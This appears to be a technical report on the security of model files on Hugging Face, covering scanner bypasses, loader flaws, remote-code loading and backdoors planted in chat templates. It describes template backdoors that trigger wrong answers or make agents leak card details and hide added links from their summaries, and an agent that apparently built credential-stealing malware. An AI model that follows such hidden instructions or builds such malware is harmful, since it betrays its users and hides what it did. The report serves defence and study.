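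An incomplete match can also weaken a warning without removing it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes a case in which PickleScan had a dangerous library on its denylist but rated some parts of it only "suspicious". Hugging Face would presumably label a file that uses those parts "caution", as it does a third of popular pickle files, so few users would notice anything unusual.

Allowlists avoid this problem but raise more false alarms. JFrog argues that strict ones slow developers down and tempt them to switch off security controls, and it prefers a denylist that a dedicated research team keeps up to date. JFrog sells such a service, but its argument still has some force, since a scanner that flags nearly everything offers little protection if people stop using it.

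Reported miss rates are much higher when researchers try to evade scanners than on ordinary test sets. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an 89% bypass rate against the best-performing scanner tested. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that its strongest attack evaded scanners 63% of the time on 1,000 generated malicious files. Those files belong to a benchmark named PickleBench, which is unrelated to DITTO's benchmark of the same name.

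These rates apply to files designed to get past a scanner, not to the average malicious upload. They matter because attackers can test their files against free scanners like PickleScan and ModelScan before uploading them. If this raised ModelScan's miss rate to 90%, about 1 in 10,600 files that passed would be malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 files before the scan. Users would learn almost nothing from a pass.

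### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scanner can have a complete list of dangerous functions and still miss an attack if it interprets the file differently from the library that loads it. In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face that the site had not marked "unsafe". Both contained code that connected to a fixed address and handed over control of the command line.

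The files used an unusual form of compression, which PyTorch's standard loading function could not open. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. For the same reason, someone who tried to load the models the usual way would not have run the code. The company thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an attack on particular users.

The pickle data inside was also damaged, which exposed a second weakness. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. Python instead runs each instruction as it reads it and stops only when it reaches a broken one, so any code earlier in the file still runs.

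ReversingLabs confirmed the difference with harmless files of its own. PickleScan warned about the intact version but reported only an error for the damaged one, even though its code still ran. Hugging Face removed the two models in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files. *nullifAI*, an entry in the attack catalogue of the open-source foundation CNCF, also records the removal and the fix.

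JFrog reported three serious flaws in PickleScan on 29 June 2025. One was the incomplete match against its denylist. The other two arose because PickleScan and PyTorch handled the same file differently. In one case, they identified the file as different types. In the other, PickleScan stopped scanning an archive because of an error that PyTorch ignored. The maintainers fixed all three flaws in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog disclosed them publicly on 2 December.

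Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* lists four closely related earlier flaws, all fixed by version 0.0.23. One arose because PickleScan relied on file extensions, and two others involved details of the archive format. The flaws that JFrog later found also involved file extensions and archives, which suggests that the earlier fixes handled particular cases and left the general problem in place. DITTO avoids much of this problem by letting the loading library unpack the file, provided that the user chooses the right loader.

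Running several scanners helps less if they share a weakness. *PYSEC-2026-1788*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a small counting error that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's own pickle scan. PickleScan's maintainers fixed the error in version 0.0.27.

### Files that no scanner has read

Scanners don't assess every file. In 2024, Casey and colleagues examined 13,466 files in formats that they considered unsafe, and found that Hugging Face had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%. Most of the 13,466 files were probably harmless, so the 38% measures how much the site's scanner examined, not how many attacks it missed. Files went unflagged mainly because the scanner looked only for pickle, but 3,160 of them were PyTorch files, which do use pickle.

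JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason. That rule would have caught the damaged files that ReversingLabs tested, because PickleScan reported an error for them. It would also block many harmless models. Counting every failed scan in PickleBench as an alarm would raise ModelScan's false positive rate from 4.9% to about 26%, nearly as high as PickleScan's, and ModelScan would still miss the seven malicious files that it read and passed.

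## File formats and loaders that limit what a file can do

Developers can publish weights in a format that cannot run code, and users can open pickle files with a loader that blocks most function calls. Neither measure depends on recognising an attack, unlike scanners, which try to pick out the dangerous files in a format that can run code.

A file format is safe if correctly written software for opening it has no instruction for running code. Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the guide to the format of that name, applies the practical test of whether someone can download a random file, open it and expect it not to run arbitrary code. A safe file does no harm when loaded, so a harmless pickle file is a safe file in an unsafe format. A safe model behaves as its users expect, which no format can ensure because the same kinds of numbers encode good and bad behaviour.

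Some formats are hard to classify. Qin and colleagues divide them into data-based formats, which hold only predefined kinds of data, and code-based formats like pickle. They count Protocol Buffers, a general data format, as data-based. But Kellas and colleagues report that ONNX, a model format built on Protocol Buffers, permits operations that attackers could abuse in some settings, though they knew of no real attack that did so. A fixed data layout therefore doesn't make a file safe if the program that loads it acts on the data in risky ways.

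### Why no scanner can be perfect

Because it can pass text to `exec`, a pickle file can contain any program that Python can run.

No scanner can always finish and correctly report whether a file does harm. For any harmless calculation, someone could make a file that performs it and then deletes the user's documents. The file does harm only if the calculation ends, so a perfect scanner could be used to tell whether any such calculation ends. No procedure can do that for every calculation, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Every scanner will therefore miss an attack, flag something harmless or give no verdict on some files.

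The proof means that no scanner can be guaranteed to accept every harmless pickle file and catch every malicious one. It does not show how often scanners fail for this reason. A scanner could still be right about every file now on Hugging Face, and most errors in published tests have simpler causes, such as a missing entry on a denylist.

A checker can still catch every harmful file by rejecting any file it cannot prove safe, but it will also reject some harmless ones. Proving a file safe is much easier when the file can call only a few functions. The pickle machine has no instruction for repeating or skipping steps, so a file gets the full power of a programming language only from the functions it calls. A loader that permits only a short list of simple functions removes that power but also shuts out models that need other functions, while a safe format has no function calls.

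### Safetensors, byte by byte

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header, written in JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the range of bytes that holds its values. The values fill the rest of the file.

Suppose a tiny model has four weights in a two-by-two grid, called `w`, and two more numbers, called `b`. Each number has the type F32, which takes up four bytes. The header is 112 characters long:

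```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
```

The whole file takes up 144 bytes.

| Position in the file | Length in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 8 | The number 112 |
| 8–119 | 112 | The header |
| 120–135 | 16 | The four values of `w` |
| 136–143 | 8 | The two values of `b` |

The byte ranges in the header count from the end of the header, and each range stops just before its second number. The loader checks that each range matches its tensor's size, which is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes for `w` and 2 × 4 = 8 bytes for `b`. It also checks that `b` starts where `w` ends and that the last tensor ends where the file ends, so it rejects a file with even one extra byte at the end. An optional header entry can hold notes, but only as text.

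The loader does not check the values themselves, which can include infinities or the special value "not a number", so a file can pass every check and still contain a broken model.

Since the header comes first, a program can inspect it without downloading the weights. An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* does this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by fetching the first eight bytes of the file and then the header. The header can be at most 100 megabytes, which stops an attacker from overloading a computer with an enormous one.

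The rule that the tensors must fill the file came from an audit by Trail of Bits. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, found that the loader checked whether the tensors followed one another but not whether the last one reached the end of the file. An attacker could therefore append other data to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might load the safetensors model while another loaded a different, backdoored Keras model from the same file. The report's PDF is also a polyglot and can be opened as a ZIP archive with four example files. After the audit, Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with extra data.

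### GGUF and the bytes after the last tensor

The header of a GGUF file consists of the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. The table after the metadata gives each tensor's name, shape, type and position. Padding makes each tensor's values start at a multiple of a set number of bytes, 32 by default, so that a program can map the file directly into memory.

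Like safetensors, GGUF has no instruction that imports or calls a function while the weights load. However, Düzgün reports that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running GGUF models, read only the byte ranges that the header specifies. A GGUF file with malware appended therefore loads normally and without a warning, while the safetensors loader would reject a safetensors file with the same addition. The malware does nothing until something else extracts and runs it.

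### PyTorch's weights-only loader

Users who have only a pickle file can still restrict what it does. PyTorch's weights-only loader runs the instructions in the file but allows imports only from a short list, mostly PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding tensors. If the file references any other function, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced this loader as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

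The loader is too strict for many models. Kellas and colleagues found functions outside its list in 219 pickle-only repositories, 15.4% of their sample. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but then they have to judge whether each one is safe.

Library developers often decide for users whether to restrict the loader. The flair library, for example, turns off the restriction because its models need functions outside the allowed list. A user who follows flair's instructions therefore gets an unrestricted loader, whatever PyTorch's default is.

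Developers can also forget to set the weights-only option. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in Transformers, whose code for resuming an interrupted training run loaded one file without that option. The flaw mainly affected people using PyTorch versions older than 2.6, because newer versions apply the restriction by default. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that another Hugging Face library loaded files unsafely, which could let a malicious file run code. The researcher reported the flaw in February 2026, version 1.0.26 fixed it, and the advisory appeared in July.

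### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single list with one for each kind of model. For example, a harmless flair model should need only the functions that the flair library uses to rebuild its models, which anyone can find in flair's source code. The program that saved the model would show more exactly which functions it needs, but developers rarely publish that program.

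Before loading anything, PickleBall analyses the library's code, starting from the class that defines the model. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows files to import and call the function that the method returns. It then examines the types of the function's arguments. If a class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It examines each class once and stops when none are left.

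The analysis produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

PickleBall then loads the model with a modified pickle machine that enforces both lists. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues. It raises an error only if the file or the model later uses the placeholder. This lets many models load even though their files refer to training settings they no longer need.

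Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and gave the same result as it did without restrictions. They also ran the weights-only loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on the same files.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, out of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, out of 252 |
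|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

Both loaders stopped every attack, at the price of rejecting many harmless models. PickleBall slowed loading by a median of only 1.75%.

The weights-only loader blocked all 95 models from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11) and loaded every model from the other 12. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two others, from the MeloTTS library, because they opened a second pickle file while running. The overall failure rates therefore depend heavily on which libraries the researchers included. Someone who uses only sentence_transformers, a text library that supplied 76 of the models, would have had no failures with either loader.

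PickleBall had 51 failures in the test. Of these, 36 came from the 51 YOLOv11 models tested and eight from the 12 YOLOv5 models. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent names: a file may refer to a component as `models.common.Conv` when the library's full name for it begins with `yolov5`. Qin and colleagues attribute them to the functions these models need, including `getattr`. Better name matching would fix most of the failures at little risk if names are the cause, but if the cause is `getattr`, allowing the models to load would also let attackers use that function. Kellas and colleagues investigated the failures in their own tool, so their explanation has more direct support, but both could apply.

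PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but none was built to get past it. Of these files, 82 came from attacks that earlier scanners had identified, and the researchers made the other two. PickleBall's lists let a file call between 61 and 64 functions, depending on the library. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combines these functions to cause harm, but they did not rule one out. They also had to edit the code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

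Nearly all of these files later became part of PickleBench, where the results of DITTO, the best scanner, look better than either loader's. But DITTO depends on a language model to judge each new attack correctly, while a restricted loader blocks any function outside its list, however the attacker plans to use it.

### How much pickle remains

The 929 recent repositories in which Qin and colleagues found pickle, 9.3% of their sample, held 9,544 pickle-based files, or about ten per repository.

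In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories. The drop to 9.3% suggests that most developers now choose another format for new models, but it does not measure how quickly pickle is disappearing, because the earlier study included repositories of any age and the later one only new ones. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the site and says that its developers are working with the PyTorch team to use it inside PyTorch.

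Older models keep pickle in wide use. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Repositories with at least one pickle file had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may not have opened the pickle version.

Pickle files also reappear when people adapt models. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file containing the training settings, even though the original developers had released the weights in safetensors.

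### What conversion removes and what it leaves

A program converts a pickle file to safetensors by loading it, extracting the tensors and writing them to a new file. The new file contains the numbers but none of the pickle file's instructions, so it doesn't carry over any malicious code.

Converting a pickle file is risky because the program first has to load it. The conversion script that Dahlgren and colleagues audited loaded files without restrictions, so a malicious file could take over the computer running the script. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and asking users to confirm before they continue. The auditors had suggested a longer-term fix of turning on the weights-only loader, which would block such files but also fail on some harmless ones. Running the conversion on an isolated machine limits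 the damage without blocking harmless files.

Conversion does not delete the original pickle file. Developers often keep it for people with older software, and anyone who loads it takes the same risk as before. Even if the developers delete it, it remains in the repository's earlier commits.

Safetensors cannot store custom code, so a model with an unusual design still needs separate Python files, and converting the weights does not make those files safe. Conversion also preserves any backdoor in the weights, because it copies their values unchanged. Users who get a converted copy from a third party have to trust that the values match the original unless they compare the two.

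### When the reader has a bug

Even if a file format has no instruction for running code, a bug in the program that reads it can let an attacker run code. For example, readers often calculate how much memory to reserve from sizes given in the file. If the result is too large for the variable that stores it, it can wrap around to a small number. The reader then reserves too little memory and may write the file's data over other parts of the program's memory, which can let the attacker run code.

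OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an error of this kind in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), published in March, describes a similar error in the same source file that the first fix did not cover. In May, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several more flaws in GGUF readers, some in llama.cpp's C++ code and others in the Python version. The reporter's own rating for the worst of them is critical.

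The 2023 audit found a similar calculation error in the safetensors library, but there it could only crash the program. Most of the library is written in Rust, a language that stops a program when it tries to read outside the permitted memory. C and C++, which llama.cpp is written in, do not check this by default. The safetensors library is also small, with about 400 lines of code in an early version, so there is less code that could contain bugs.

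Dahlgren and colleagues reported ten issues in safetensors, none of high severity. Hugging Face resolved nine and left the tenth, which concerned tensors with no values, because PyTorch sometimes produces them. Two consultants did the audit in one week. It is good evidence about the 2023 version, but they may have missed bugs, and developers may have added others later.

Two programs could also load different weights from the same valid-looking file if their JSON readers handle duplicate names differently. When a header lists the same tensor name twice, Hugging Face's loader rejects the file, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular Go reader keeps the first. Hugging Face's guide now forbids duplicate names and warns that other readers may not enforce the rule.

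Restricted pickle loaders have the same weakness. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory in PyTorch's weights-only loader and possibly run code, even though the loader was enforcing its list. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, but anyone with an older version remains exposed. A hub's label cannot show which users are exposed because it is assigned without information about the version they have installed.

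## Code, configuration and chat templates shipped with the weights

A safetensors file holds only numbers, but the repository can also contain Python files, which can do anything on the computer that the user can do. A configuration file can direct the library to run them, and a chat template can add text the user never typed to a conversation. Even an accurate scan of the weights will miss problems in these other files.

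### How a configuration entry leads to code

Transformers has no code for a newly invented kind of layer, so the developer has to supply that code with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that every user would otherwise have to rebuild the design by hand.

The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` maps classes the library may need to classes in the repository's own Python files. When a user loads the model and allows remote code, the library looks up the entry, downloads the corresponding file and imports it. Python runs a file's top-level statements during import, so the uploader's code can run before the library loads any weights.

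By default, the library stops before the import and shows an error. GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41* quotes the message from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The message names the file that contains custom code, links to it, and includes an instruction to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to continue. Someone who only wants the model to work will probably follow that instruction.

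The `trust_remote_code` setting is all or nothing, unlike PyTorch's weights-only loader, which accepts some functions and refuses others. With `trust_remote_code=True`, the model's code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts, so it can read the user's documents, passwords and access keys and send them elsewhere.

Reading the Python files first helps, but they may download more code when they run, and reading them doesn't reveal what that code will contain. Bandit, a code checker, recorded 4,415 cases of the weakness "download of code without integrity check" in the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues studied.

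Other software sometimes turns the setting on without asking the user. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58116* describes this in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for training and running language models. Up to version 0.9.5, the tool passed `trust_remote_code=True` every time it loaded a model, so anyone with access to its web interface could enter the name of a malicious repository and run code on the server.

### How many repositories include custom code

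Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five hubs. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
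| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The Hugging Face share is small, but it counts every repository equally, however many people use it. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, as their example of a model with custom code. Of the affected repositories on Hugging Face, 64.4% are for text generation. Developers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022 and a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The count may include some repositories that load without their custom code, because a matching file name was enough for inclusion.

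The researchers then worked out which Python files could run during loading. They started from the files the library opens first and traced every function call from there. Of 128,487 Python files across the five hubs, 67,009 were reachable this way.

Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the repositories. None reported anything in the code that could run during loading. The researchers explain that these tools mainly inspect serialised model files, so a clean result is poor evidence that the Python code is harmless.

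General code checkers read Python, but they mostly look for careless programming. Bandit found at least one weakness in 2,824 (7.7%) of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its warnings concerned `assert`, an ordinary Python statement that stops a program if a condition is false. Another checker, Semgrep, flagged 1,691 repositories, mostly for unsafe deserialisation, such as the use of pickle. Neither result shows how many of these repositories are malicious. A program that steals passwords can be well-written code that opens a file and contacts a server, as many legitimate programs do.

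### When the trust check and the code load are in different places

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off relies on the library to enforce that choice. Diffusers did not enforce it in several situations before version 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani (2026), researchers at the security company Zafran, reported on 27 July that a malicious repository could silently run code on any machine that loaded it with an affected version.

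The Diffusers library loads a pipeline, which is a set of models and the steps that turn a prompt into an image. It first requests the configuration file, then the remaining files. It checked for custom code after the first request but loaded the code later, in another part of the program. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the fault arose because the check was inside the download function, so any route that skipped or shortened the download also skipped the check.

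Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three ways in which this went wrong.

- In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader disagreed about which files mattered. If the user had not chosen a custom pipeline, the loader turned that empty choice into a file name and ran the file if the repository contained one. The check used different code and ignored that name.
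- In CVE-2026-45804, the repository changed between the two requests. The library checked a harmless configuration and then downloaded a version that pointed to custom code.
- CVE-2026-44513 covers three more routes around the check. One of them skipped it entirely when a user loaded a copy already saved on the computer.

The change between requests is harder to exploit than the other two. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, and the attack worked only on a user's first download, before the computer had saved a copy. Zafran noted that an attacker who controlled a popular repository could still succeed by briefly publishing a malicious configuration and then restoring the old one. If a repository had a million first downloads a month, spread evenly, about 0.39 would begin each second, and a single change would fall inside some user's gap roughly one time in nine.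 The chance of catching any particular user would be very small, but the attacker could repeat the change.

Scanning the repository does little against this attack, because the outcome depends on which version the library fetches during those 0.3 seconds. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes the same weakness on the user's side, where the library validated the files and later loaded them from a saved folder whose contents could change between the two steps.

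Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on 1 May and moved the check to the step that loads the code, so the check now applies to every route. The library has about seven million downloads a month, and people who have not updated it remain exposed.

Transformers has had similar failures. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-5241* describes one in version 5.2.0, in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Even if the user set `trust_remote_code=False`, the library took the setting for a nested part of the model from the repository's own `config.json`, so the uploader could allow their own code to run.

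Pluto Security reported a flaw that let a malicious configuration run code without any unusual setting. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on computers that also had the kernels package installed. Pluto estimates that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in the six months before the fix. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads, and the figure does not show how many computers had kernels installed or ever loaded a malicious model.

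All of these flaws let hostile code run on the computers of users who had correctly turned remote code off. Keeping it off is still good advice, but it protects users only if their library enforces the setting.

### Repositories with hostile code and no weights

On 24 November 2026, an account on Hugging Face published a repository that posed as a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the repository. An agent is a program in which a language model can use tools, for example to run commands. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

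The repository contained the same credential-stealing program in several places. An `auto_map` entry pointed to malicious Python files that would run for anyone who allowed remote code. Two pickle files carried another copy, and the chat template contained code meant to escape the restricted engine that normally processes templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and the restricted engine in Transformers blocks the template attack. Some servers process templates without that restriction and would have been exposed.

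The program collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and sent them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. It first ran 14 seconds after it was uploaded, on the agent's own machine, and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog used this leak to trace the repository to ARTEX.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a repository that posed as a Mistral model but contained no weights. ThreatRoundup reported that Hugging Face gave no warning about it. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine because the danger was in the Python files and the configuration entry that pointed to them.

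Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. Only two posed as usable models. Nine were malformed repositories the agent used to test how a tokenizer loads, and the other two were meant to receive stolen data. Those two were empty, so JFrog knows of no victims other than the agent itself.

An attacker doesn't need `trust_remote_code` if users can be persuaded to run a program themselves. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 told visitors to download the folder and run a script that would supposedly set up the model. The Hacker News reports that the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing page. The attackers could therefore change what the script did without changing the repository, and a scan that runs only on new commits would not have been triggered. Researchers later found six more repositories with a similar script.

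### How a chat template changes a prompt

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn in a conversation begins and ends. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language for producing text that can repeat steps, test conditions and insert words.

Suppose Alder, the invented company, wants its contract summariser, Heron, to use British spelling. It edits Heron's chat template to put "Use British spelling." before every request. When a user types "Summarise clause 4.", the model receives both sentences, but the chat window shows only the user's. The summary contains "licence" and "honour", and the user may assume that Heron learned British spelling in training.

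Alder could also make the template add "Mention the notice period." only when the request contains the word "lease". Someone who tried Heron on employment contracts would see nothing unusual, because for those requests the altered template produces the same text as the original. An attacker can add a harmful instruction with a condition in the same way.

Altered templates are easy to confuse with hostile code and with altered weights, but they work differently and need different checks.

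| | Hostile code | Altered template | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | A program that the loading software runs | The text that the model reads | The numbers that determine the model's answers |
| What it affects first | The user's computer | The model's answers | The model's answers |
| How to look for it | Read or trace the code | Read the template | Study the model's behaviour or its internal calculations |

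A template can also run hostile code if the software that processes it does not limit it enough. In 2024 a researcher found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, and its developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that they used a remote-code loader and a template hidden in the dataset's configuration to run code on one of the company's machines.

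Restricting the template engine prevents such attacks, but a template can still add a harmful sentence because templates are designed to add text.

### What altered templates can do

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well backdoors in chat templates work on 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They changed only the templates.

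In the first experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without a trigger phrase. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, which an ordinary user might well type. When it appeared, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. By comparing the four conditions, the researchers could separate the effect of the hidden instruction from the effects of the trigger phrase and any accidental damage to the template.

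With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia and named Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
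|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they say their study does not establish a cause. Qwen3-4B is the clear exception to the general collapse in accuracy, since it still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

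In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models never included the address without the trigger, but when the trigger was present they included it in about 90% of answers if instructed to show it openly, 81% if instructed to hide it in the formatting and 67% if instructed to encode it.

The researchers repeated their tests on three of the 18 models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs that run language models. The success rates differed from those with llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because each program processes the template before passing the text to the model. A user is unlikely to avoid the attack by switching programs.

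Altered templates are more dangerous when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests for agents, using hidden instructions to try to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. On AgentDojo, which includes banking, email and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%.

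Qwen3-8B's lower attack success rate is weak evidence that it resists the attack. In most failed attempts, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or reached the length limit before the model acted. A longer limit might have raised the success rate.

On the other test, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of trials with Mistral-8B. Two defences that separate or repeat parts of the prompt barely changed this rate. A third, which warns the model about hidden instructions, lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The abstract's claim that the attack got past every defence tested therefore needs a qualification. These defences target hostile text in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, whereas the template places its instruction alongside the operator's own.

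Fogel and colleagues also tested two complete agents. One bought goods in a mock shop, and in all four triggered runs it sent the (fictitious) card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. The other wrote web applications. After a common request from the developer, it added a link to a hostile script without mentioning it in its summary. Each agent had only four or five triggered runs, too few for a reliable success rate, but the tests show that a line of added text can lead to code running on someone else's computer when an agent writes or runs that code.

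### Looking for altered templates

The researchers uploaded several of their altered GGUF models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans, including those from Protect AI and JFrog, raised no warnings. Each scanner was working as intended, because a template that only adds text contains no malware pattern, pickle instruction or forbidden function call.

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, an altered template is readable. A user can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it with the original developer's published version, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The comparison shows every added line, but it requires a trustworthy original and also flags harmless changes. Many people have good reasons to adapt a template, such as adding their own safety rules or supporting other software.

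A model's page may not show the chat template in the file a user downloads, so the user needs to check the file itself. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) found that when a repository contained several GGUF files, Hugging Face's page displayed only the template from the first one. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the files people were more likely to download. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, but that it would keep the point in mind for future designs. LM Studio, which also received a report, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

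Hubs could instead scan templates for suspicious structure. A backdoored template usually loops through the messages, checks the user's words for a particular phrase and adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that a scanner for this pattern would have caught their own altered models, but they concede that an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the pattern without changing what the template does.

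Manual review may be more practical for templates than for pickle files, because uploaders mostly copy them. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, with only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, a team could read them all in about 520 hours. After that, it would need to read only new ones, and Hugging Face could warn users about any template that nobody had approved. Templates are short enough for a person to judge, though a reviewer might still miss a well-disguised condition.

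Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, tried something similar for the software company Splunk. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. Hodgkinson extracted their templates, removed duplicates and was left with roughly 50 worth inspecting. None was malicious, and he called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". Some templates differed from the ones their repositories displayed, but only in style or in support for other software.

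To save time, Hodgkinson's program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is. That was sensible for reading templates, but it left the rest of most files unexamined.

Users can also avoid relying on the chat template in a GGUF file. In one test, Fogel and colleagues made llama.cpp's server load its template from a separate file. Users can supply the original developer's template this way, but doing so does not remove anything else hidden in the GGUF file.

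### The campaigns of November 2026

Ten months after Hodgkinson's survey, Düzgün found attackers using altered templates. On 26 November, he scanned all public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two accounts were responsible, using different methods.

The account timdedid published three models aimed at people who use agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the chat template added a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This instruction did not appear in the on-screen conversation. What the script did is unknown, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press account of Düzgün's findings.

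The account Mir2k published two models advertised as uncensored in an attack that needed the user's help. Each GGUF file contained a Windows program called ollie, which gives an outsider control of the computer. The program was after the last tensor, where loaders do not read, so the models worked normally.

The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file on disk and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the computer. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* suggests that the malware runs as soon as an application reads the new template, which does not match Düzgün's description.

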